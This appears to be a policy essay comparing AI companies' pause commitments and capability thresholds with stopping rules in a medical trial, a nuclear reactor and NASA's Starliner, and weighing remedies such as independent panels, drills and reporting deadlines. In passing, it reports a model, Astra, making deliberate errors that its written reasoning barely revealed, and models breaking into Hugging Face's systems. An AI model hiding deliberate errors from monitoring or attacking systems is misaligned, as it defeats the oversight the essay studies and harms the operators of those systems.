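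When the plant shut down in February, inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, nine of which went through the metal far enough to leak. Workers then unexpectedly found that acid in the cooling water had eaten a hole about 5 inches long and 6 inches deep in the vessel's lid, leaving only a steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the water. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, calls this the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

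### Did money decide it?

The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that the agency considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize the decision because of the hole, and pointed out that the NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date and that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted.

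The choice of February 16 supports the inspector general, although Meserve is right that the staff did not know about the hole and that December 31 was not a binding deadline. FirstEnergy had told the agency that it could not start refueling any sooner because its new fuel would not have arrived. The agency accepted the earliest date the fuel supply allowed, and nobody had calculated that the nozzles would be safe until then but not afterward.

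Cost was also officially part of the decision. One of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", and the director told the inspector general that staff should consider a plant's "business case" if safety was maintained. The people deciding owned no part of the plant, but their agency had asked them to weigh its expenses, so people with no financial stake in a decision can still give weight to its cost to others.

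Staff chose the December 31 deadline because it gave plants five months to find scarce inspectors and equipment. They had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe on January 5. The 30-hour limit in the license is probably no easier to justify to the hour, but operators don't have to defend it each time it applies. That makes it much more protective than a deadline people can reopen whenever it becomes inconvenient.

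The hole also shows why a crude rule can be safer than a careful analysis. The staff correctly analyzed the danger they knew about, an ejected nozzle. The ban on leaks would have protected the plant from the corrosion too, because it required a shutdown whatever the leak might lead to.

The NRC also failed to record its exception properly. It had no attendance list or notes from the November 28 meeting. It told FirstEnergy in December 2001 that it would document its reasons, then took a year to do so. Meserve accepted this criticism and ordered changes. By the time the agency wrote down its reasons, the staff knew how many cracks the inspection had found, so nobody could be certain which arguments had persuaded them in 2001.

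### Bringing Starliner home empty

NASA made a better decision in August 2024, although through a poor process. Boeing's Starliner capsule had carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station that June, on a test flight meant to last 8 to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the crew and controllers could not fully control the capsule. They recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether Starliner was safe enough to take the astronauts home.

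The decision went to an agency-level review. NASA (2024) had explained beforehand that staff can present formal dissents at this stage. On August 24 the agency announced that the capsule would return without its crew because the "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Under this rule-out standard, disagreement among the experts counted against flying. Supercluster's *Astronauts Will Return Home on Dragon After Starliner Mission Fails* (2024) reported that senior officials were unanimous and that the program responsible for Starliner had recommended the decision. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, credited the lessons of the two lost space shuttles.

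Another thruster failed on the way down in September. The capsule landed safely, but it had no backup left for one direction of control. NASA's investigators later concluded that a crew would have died if the remaining thruster had failed too.

NASA had an alternative that shuttle launch managers lacked. Wilmore and Williams could stay on the station and return in a SpaceX capsule, which they did in March 2025. NASA had to reserve two seats for them on that mission, and they spent about nine months in orbit, but the choice didn't end anyone's program. NASA might have found the same standard harder to apply if Starliner had been the only way home.

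### What the investigation found

In September 2024, officials described the debate over Starliner's return as tense but not heated, according to The Space Review (2024). NASA's investigators heard a different account in the 66 interviews they drew on to describe the organization in their 312-page report, which the agency published in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes people who remembered "yelling in meetings". Some thought they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One of them said that arguing against the program felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

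The mission team's meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case the team decided how the crew would return. Engineers complained that they had too little time to analyze the data between meetings. It is hard for a team to prepare a dissent when it doesn't know when the decision will be made.

The investigators traced part of the problem to NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts. Jared Isaacman, Nelson's successor, wrote in a letter to staff that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, 2026). Boeing had an obvious stake in a crewed return, but some NASA managers also believed they could succeed only if Starliner flew.

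NASA also skipped a step that would have taken the investigation away from those managers. Its rules call for declaring a mishap when damage exceeds a set amount, and by Isaacman's account the losses were a hundred times the threshold for Type A, the most serious category. The agency did not declare a mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, and the program at first investigated itself. NASA declared a Type A mishap in February 2026, 20 months after the thrusters failed.

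In this part of the case, a preset rule did not hold. People who cared about the program avoided the declaration even though the limit was clear and the figures were far beyond it. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought an early declaration would also have helped with the return decision. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that without one, it was unclear for too long who had the authority to decide, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. He contrasted NASA's search for a way to bring the crew home on Starliner with an approach that would have ruled out the capsule unless engineers could ensure that the failures would not recur.

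NASA has been stricter about letting Starliner fly again. Isaacman wrote that no crew would board it until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Managers had been planning an uncrewed flight for as early as April 2026. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that, as of June, the flight still had no date and could be up to a year away. So far, NASA has kept its restart condition, which depends on completed work, even as the schedule has slipped.

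### What AI thresholds lack

The table compares the limits in these cases with the capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

| | Hormone trial | Reactor license | Starliner's return | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A number, with the test chosen in advance | Conditions that operators can mostly measure | General safety requirements | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |
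| Who decides | The NIH, advised by an independent board | The license sets the response; the regulator grants exceptions | Senior NASA officials | Company executives |
| Timing | A look every six months | Hours or days to repair or shut down | No fixed date | Regular tests, but no deadline for settling a doubtful result |
| Exceptions | The board gives its reasons | Written, with an end date | Formal dissents at the final review | Escape clauses, mainly for rivals' behavior |

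The stopping rules in the hormone trial and the reactor license had all four features and worked with little dispute. NASA reached a sound decision about Starliner with fewer of them, but only after weeks of argument. At Davis-Besse the limit was clear, but the operators had no way to measure the leak while the reactor ran. An AI company is in a similar position if it can't determine from its tests whether a model has crossed a threshold.

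AI companies could borrow the correction for repeated looks, but they would need it to prevent false reassurance rather than false alarms. If a model breaks into a hardened system on its fifth attempt, the alarm is real because the model has shown that it can do it. But a company could also repeat a test until a dangerous model looks safe. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models will wrongly clear 10% of them. If the company may run five independent versions and rely on whichever result it likes best, it will wrongly clear 41%. Medical researchers must say in advance how many looks they will take and what result they need at each one. Anthropic set no such standard for its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

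No major AI company has given people without a stake in the outcome the power to decide whether to pause. Anthropic's outside reviewers come closest to a monitoring board, but they usually comment after the executives have decided, whereas the hormone trial's board saw the results before the NIH decided.

Deadlines are the easiest of these features to copy. OpenAI already has a 30-minute limit for security alerts, but it has no equivalent for capabilities. A company can label a model "cannot rule out" and leave the question open indefinitely, whereas a plant missing a required test has a limited time to produce the result.

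Like the NRC's exceptions, the escape clauses at OpenAI and, until 2026, Anthropic required a company to say so if it used one. But these clauses set no end date for an exception, and they let the company grant it to itself. They also didn't cover the most common way around a limit, which is to decide that it doesn't apply. OpenAI decided this about GPT-5.3-Codex, so it didn't need an exception.

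## What makes a pause commitment more likely to be kept?

AI companies could strengthen their frameworks a good deal by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

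The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, but the best practices combined would have scored 75%. The scores are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's removal of its pause promise. Governance is probably also the easiest part to improve, because other industries have already worked out how to do it.

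### Letting outsiders declare a crossing

The executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also answer for the company's losses from a pause, which an outside panel would not. In the earlier worked example, the company stayed silent after a positive test because it counted only its own losses. A panel that counted the harm to everyone else would have declared a crossing.

The monitoring board in the hormone trial is good evidence for using an independent panel, but independence was not enough at Davis-Besse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no stake in the plant's profits and still let it keep running. A panel therefore also needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, or it may end up demanding proof of danger before it enforces a pause.

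Most companies fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a role like a chief risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks also left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic's chief executive calls for "embedded evaluators" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see evidence that the company removes from its public reports, but they would have no power to stop a training run. Amodei would give that power to the government.

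An outside panel would need access to valuable secrets, and few organizations have the necessary expertise. In September 2026, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for two California bills that might help (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). One would set up a process for recognizing qualified independent assessors, and the other would set standards for AI auditors.

A company could still influence the panel's verdict by controlling the evidence. It might give the panel an early version of the model, or test the model with mediocre tools. Evaluators embedded in the company may also come to share the outlook of the people they work with every day, which is a reason to replace them regularly.

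### Rehearsing a halt

A declaration is of little use if the company can't stop the work. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on September 20, and a drill might have revealed the fault earlier.

Google has run company-wide disaster exercises since 2006. In *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), Kripa Krishnan, who managed them, described one in which staff needed diesel for backup generators. They didn't know Google had an emergency spending procedure, so they found a colleague willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

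An AI company could rehearse the decision as well as the shutdown. It could give its safety advisers and chief executive invented test results, some ambiguous, and ask for a decision by the end of the day. The exercise would show whether anyone remembers to tell the board, and whether staff know which jobs to stop. It would take a few hours of senior people's time, plus some computing time if engineers stopped real jobs.

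A company can easily stage a drill badly, for example by announcing it in advance and stopping only a job that nobody needs. Even a realistic drill tests whether the company is able to stop, and is weak evidence of whether executives would be willing to when billions of dollars depend on it.

Anthropic recently came closer to a full rehearsal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from existing text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

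That makes Anthropic's postponement better evidence of willingness to pause than OpenAI's halts, especially because Anthropic listed on the stock market in the same month. But Amodei said only that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the restart depends on its leaders' confidence. The company also continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

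### Freezing the rule

Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before having to apply it, and Silicon Valley Bank changed its deposit model while it was over its limit. A freeze on loosening the rules would prevent such changes. Once an AI model came close to a threshold, the company could still make its rules stricter, but any looser rule would apply only to later models. Similarly, under the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to change their pay, but the change takes effect only after the next election.

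Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They recommend change logs because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so a company can use a new rule before explaining it.

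A freeze would sometimes keep a mistaken standard in place. Even if Anthropic was right that its old standard was too strict, it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or release the model while admitting that it had not met the standard. The admission would have been embarrassing, but the public would have learned more from it than from a new definition.

A company could also get around a freeze by changing the rule before the freeze starts, since someone has to decide when a model is "close". Or it could leave the rule alone and change the test, as Anthropic did when it lowered the cutoff for its virus trial. A freeze would work better if it began automatically at the start of each major training run and covered test cutoffs and definitions too.

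### Reporting a suspected crossing on time

A deadline for reporting a suspected threshold crossing would make it harder for a company to decide privately whether it had crossed. OpenAI told the public about its doubts over Astra within a day. In a private report in August, Anthropic put its research speedup just below the threshold, but the public learned this only in November.

Some existing rules set deadlines that start from a specified event. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training computation. US-listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they may not unreasonably delay that decision.

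An AI company could put off forming a suspicion in the same way. The deadline should therefore run from something staff can't easily reinterpret, such as a score above a published cutoff. This would produce false alarms, and people might start ignoring the notices. Attackers could also learn from public notices which models are worth stealing. A confidential notice to a regulator would avoid much of this, but outside critics couldn't check what the company did next.

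Lehane supports a narrower duty for companies to promptly notify any organization whose systems their models have broken into and materially affected. That would have covered Hugging Face. It would not cover a model that had gained the ability to break into systems but had not yet done so.

### Giving staff the right to stop work

Offshore oil workers have "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job they think poses an imminent danger. US regulators made it compulsory in 2013 and prohibited reprisals. A designated person decides when work can resume and must document the decision.

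Giving workers the right to stop a job does not ensure that they will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that right in April 2010, but nobody stopped the job after a pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed. The explosion that followed killed 11 people.

The RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in several industries in 2010. The employees said they intervened in about 39% of the unsafe acts they saw, and that they often kept quiet because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. Weber and colleagues (2018) took the title of their paper, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done," from a worker's remark. They studied what makes it easier or harder for workers to stop a job.

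If five people saw the same danger and each independently had a 39% chance of intervening, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would intervene. But colleagues who face the same deadline and manager tend to stay silent for the same reasons. Stopping a training run that the whole company is waiting for is also much harder than telling a colleague to put on a harness.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule already gives its staff a similar right for security alerts. Capability thresholds are harder, because an engineer can't see that a model has become able to design a pathogen. A more useful right would let employees demand a test and keep the model at its current stage until the company had run the test. Some would demand unnecessary tests, so the company might require two or three people to ask together. Managers could still punish employees who ask, for example by passing them over for promotion,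 which is harder to prove as retaliation than firing them.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It doesn't give anyone the right to stop a run.

### What the law adds

None of the main American measures contains a general duty to pause.

| | What it requires | When | Does it compel a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework promises one |
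| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | No general duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | No general duty |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; minimum standards for internal controls | By December 31, 2026; standards by January 31, 2027 | No; the accord is voluntary |

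New York came closest to a ban. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature later agreed to drop that provision.

The European Commission can go further and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But that power covers what a company puts on the market, so it works much better for stopping a release than a training run.

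California can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but this helps only if the rules are strict. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe, "as required per our preparedness framework". But the document OpenAI designated for the California law leaves out the instruction to halt. Enforcement may even encourage companies to be vague, because vague promises are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

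The fines are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI earned that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's limit for a first violation is the same, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A fine might still hurt a company's reputation, but the money alone would not change a decision about a major run.

Auditors could discover that a company had skipped a required test or ignored its own decision-making procedure. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord would bring in auditors sooner than the Illinois law. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire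 outside auditors by the end of December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to measure the companies against.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Although the suit concerns past harm, it could encourage earlier halts if it succeeds, because a company that kept training with weak isolation would risk being held responsible for what its models did. But the threat of a lawsuit could also make companies less willing to publish evidence of their own doubts.

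### A wait before each new model helps build the next

The remedies so far would mostly bind one company at a time, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on November 30 for strict limits.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

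The proposal avoids one of the hardest parts of a pause commitment, which is deciding whether the new model is dangerous. But someone must still decide whether it is "significantly" more capable than the last one. A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualified, or it could describe capabilities work as safety or infrastructure work.

A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do as much as they would have done in 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays them by 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when AI is accelerating research the most, and the delays add up over successive models.

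Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by a total of about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from models built by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, so neither independently confirms the other. Amodei had suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the wait alone would add much less time than that.

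Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how small he considers it. Lifland thinks it is worth having, partly as practice. Anthropic accepted 14 days alone but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a voluntary promise.

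### A shared limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The proposal is essentially a pause commitment shared by several companies.

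One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. At one in four, its perplexity is 4. If every company measures perplexity on the same text, the result is much harder to argue about than a phrase such as "meaningful help to novices".

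Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects to relying on perplexity. Companies measure it after pretraining, so the measurement doesn't capture anything a model learns later from reinforcement learning. He also argues that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on perplexity would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

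Some evidence supports his first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies would have a new reason to concentrate on the later stages of training. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning in August because of security problems, so a rule that encouraged more of it could make companies rely more on a dangerous stage of training.

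Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. This condition is sensible, and Astra might have had trouble meeting it because its written reasoning revealed so few of its deliberate errors. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they do, each company would decide for itself whether it had reached the limit.

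### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios column summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for instance through rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Karpf had raised a related concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

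The charge that Anthropic wants to protect its lead is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators would cost a company of Anthropic's size relatively little but could burden a newcomer. OpenAI wants to reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the few companies that build the most capable models. The waiting period applies to significantly more capable models, so it would mostly restrain the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. A limit on capability would have a similar effect, so both would be odd rules for Anthropic to ask for if it wanted to protect its lead.

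Sacks argued in September that companies worried about the pace could slow down voluntarily, and that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily, though only for short periods.

Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. He argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that complying with AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits and that states should be free to set stricter rules than Congress in most areas. Asking for continued exposure to lawsuits is hard to reconcile with a plan designed only to protect incumbents. He also rejects the idea that liability alone is enough, and liability is weakest against damage that no company could afford to pay for.
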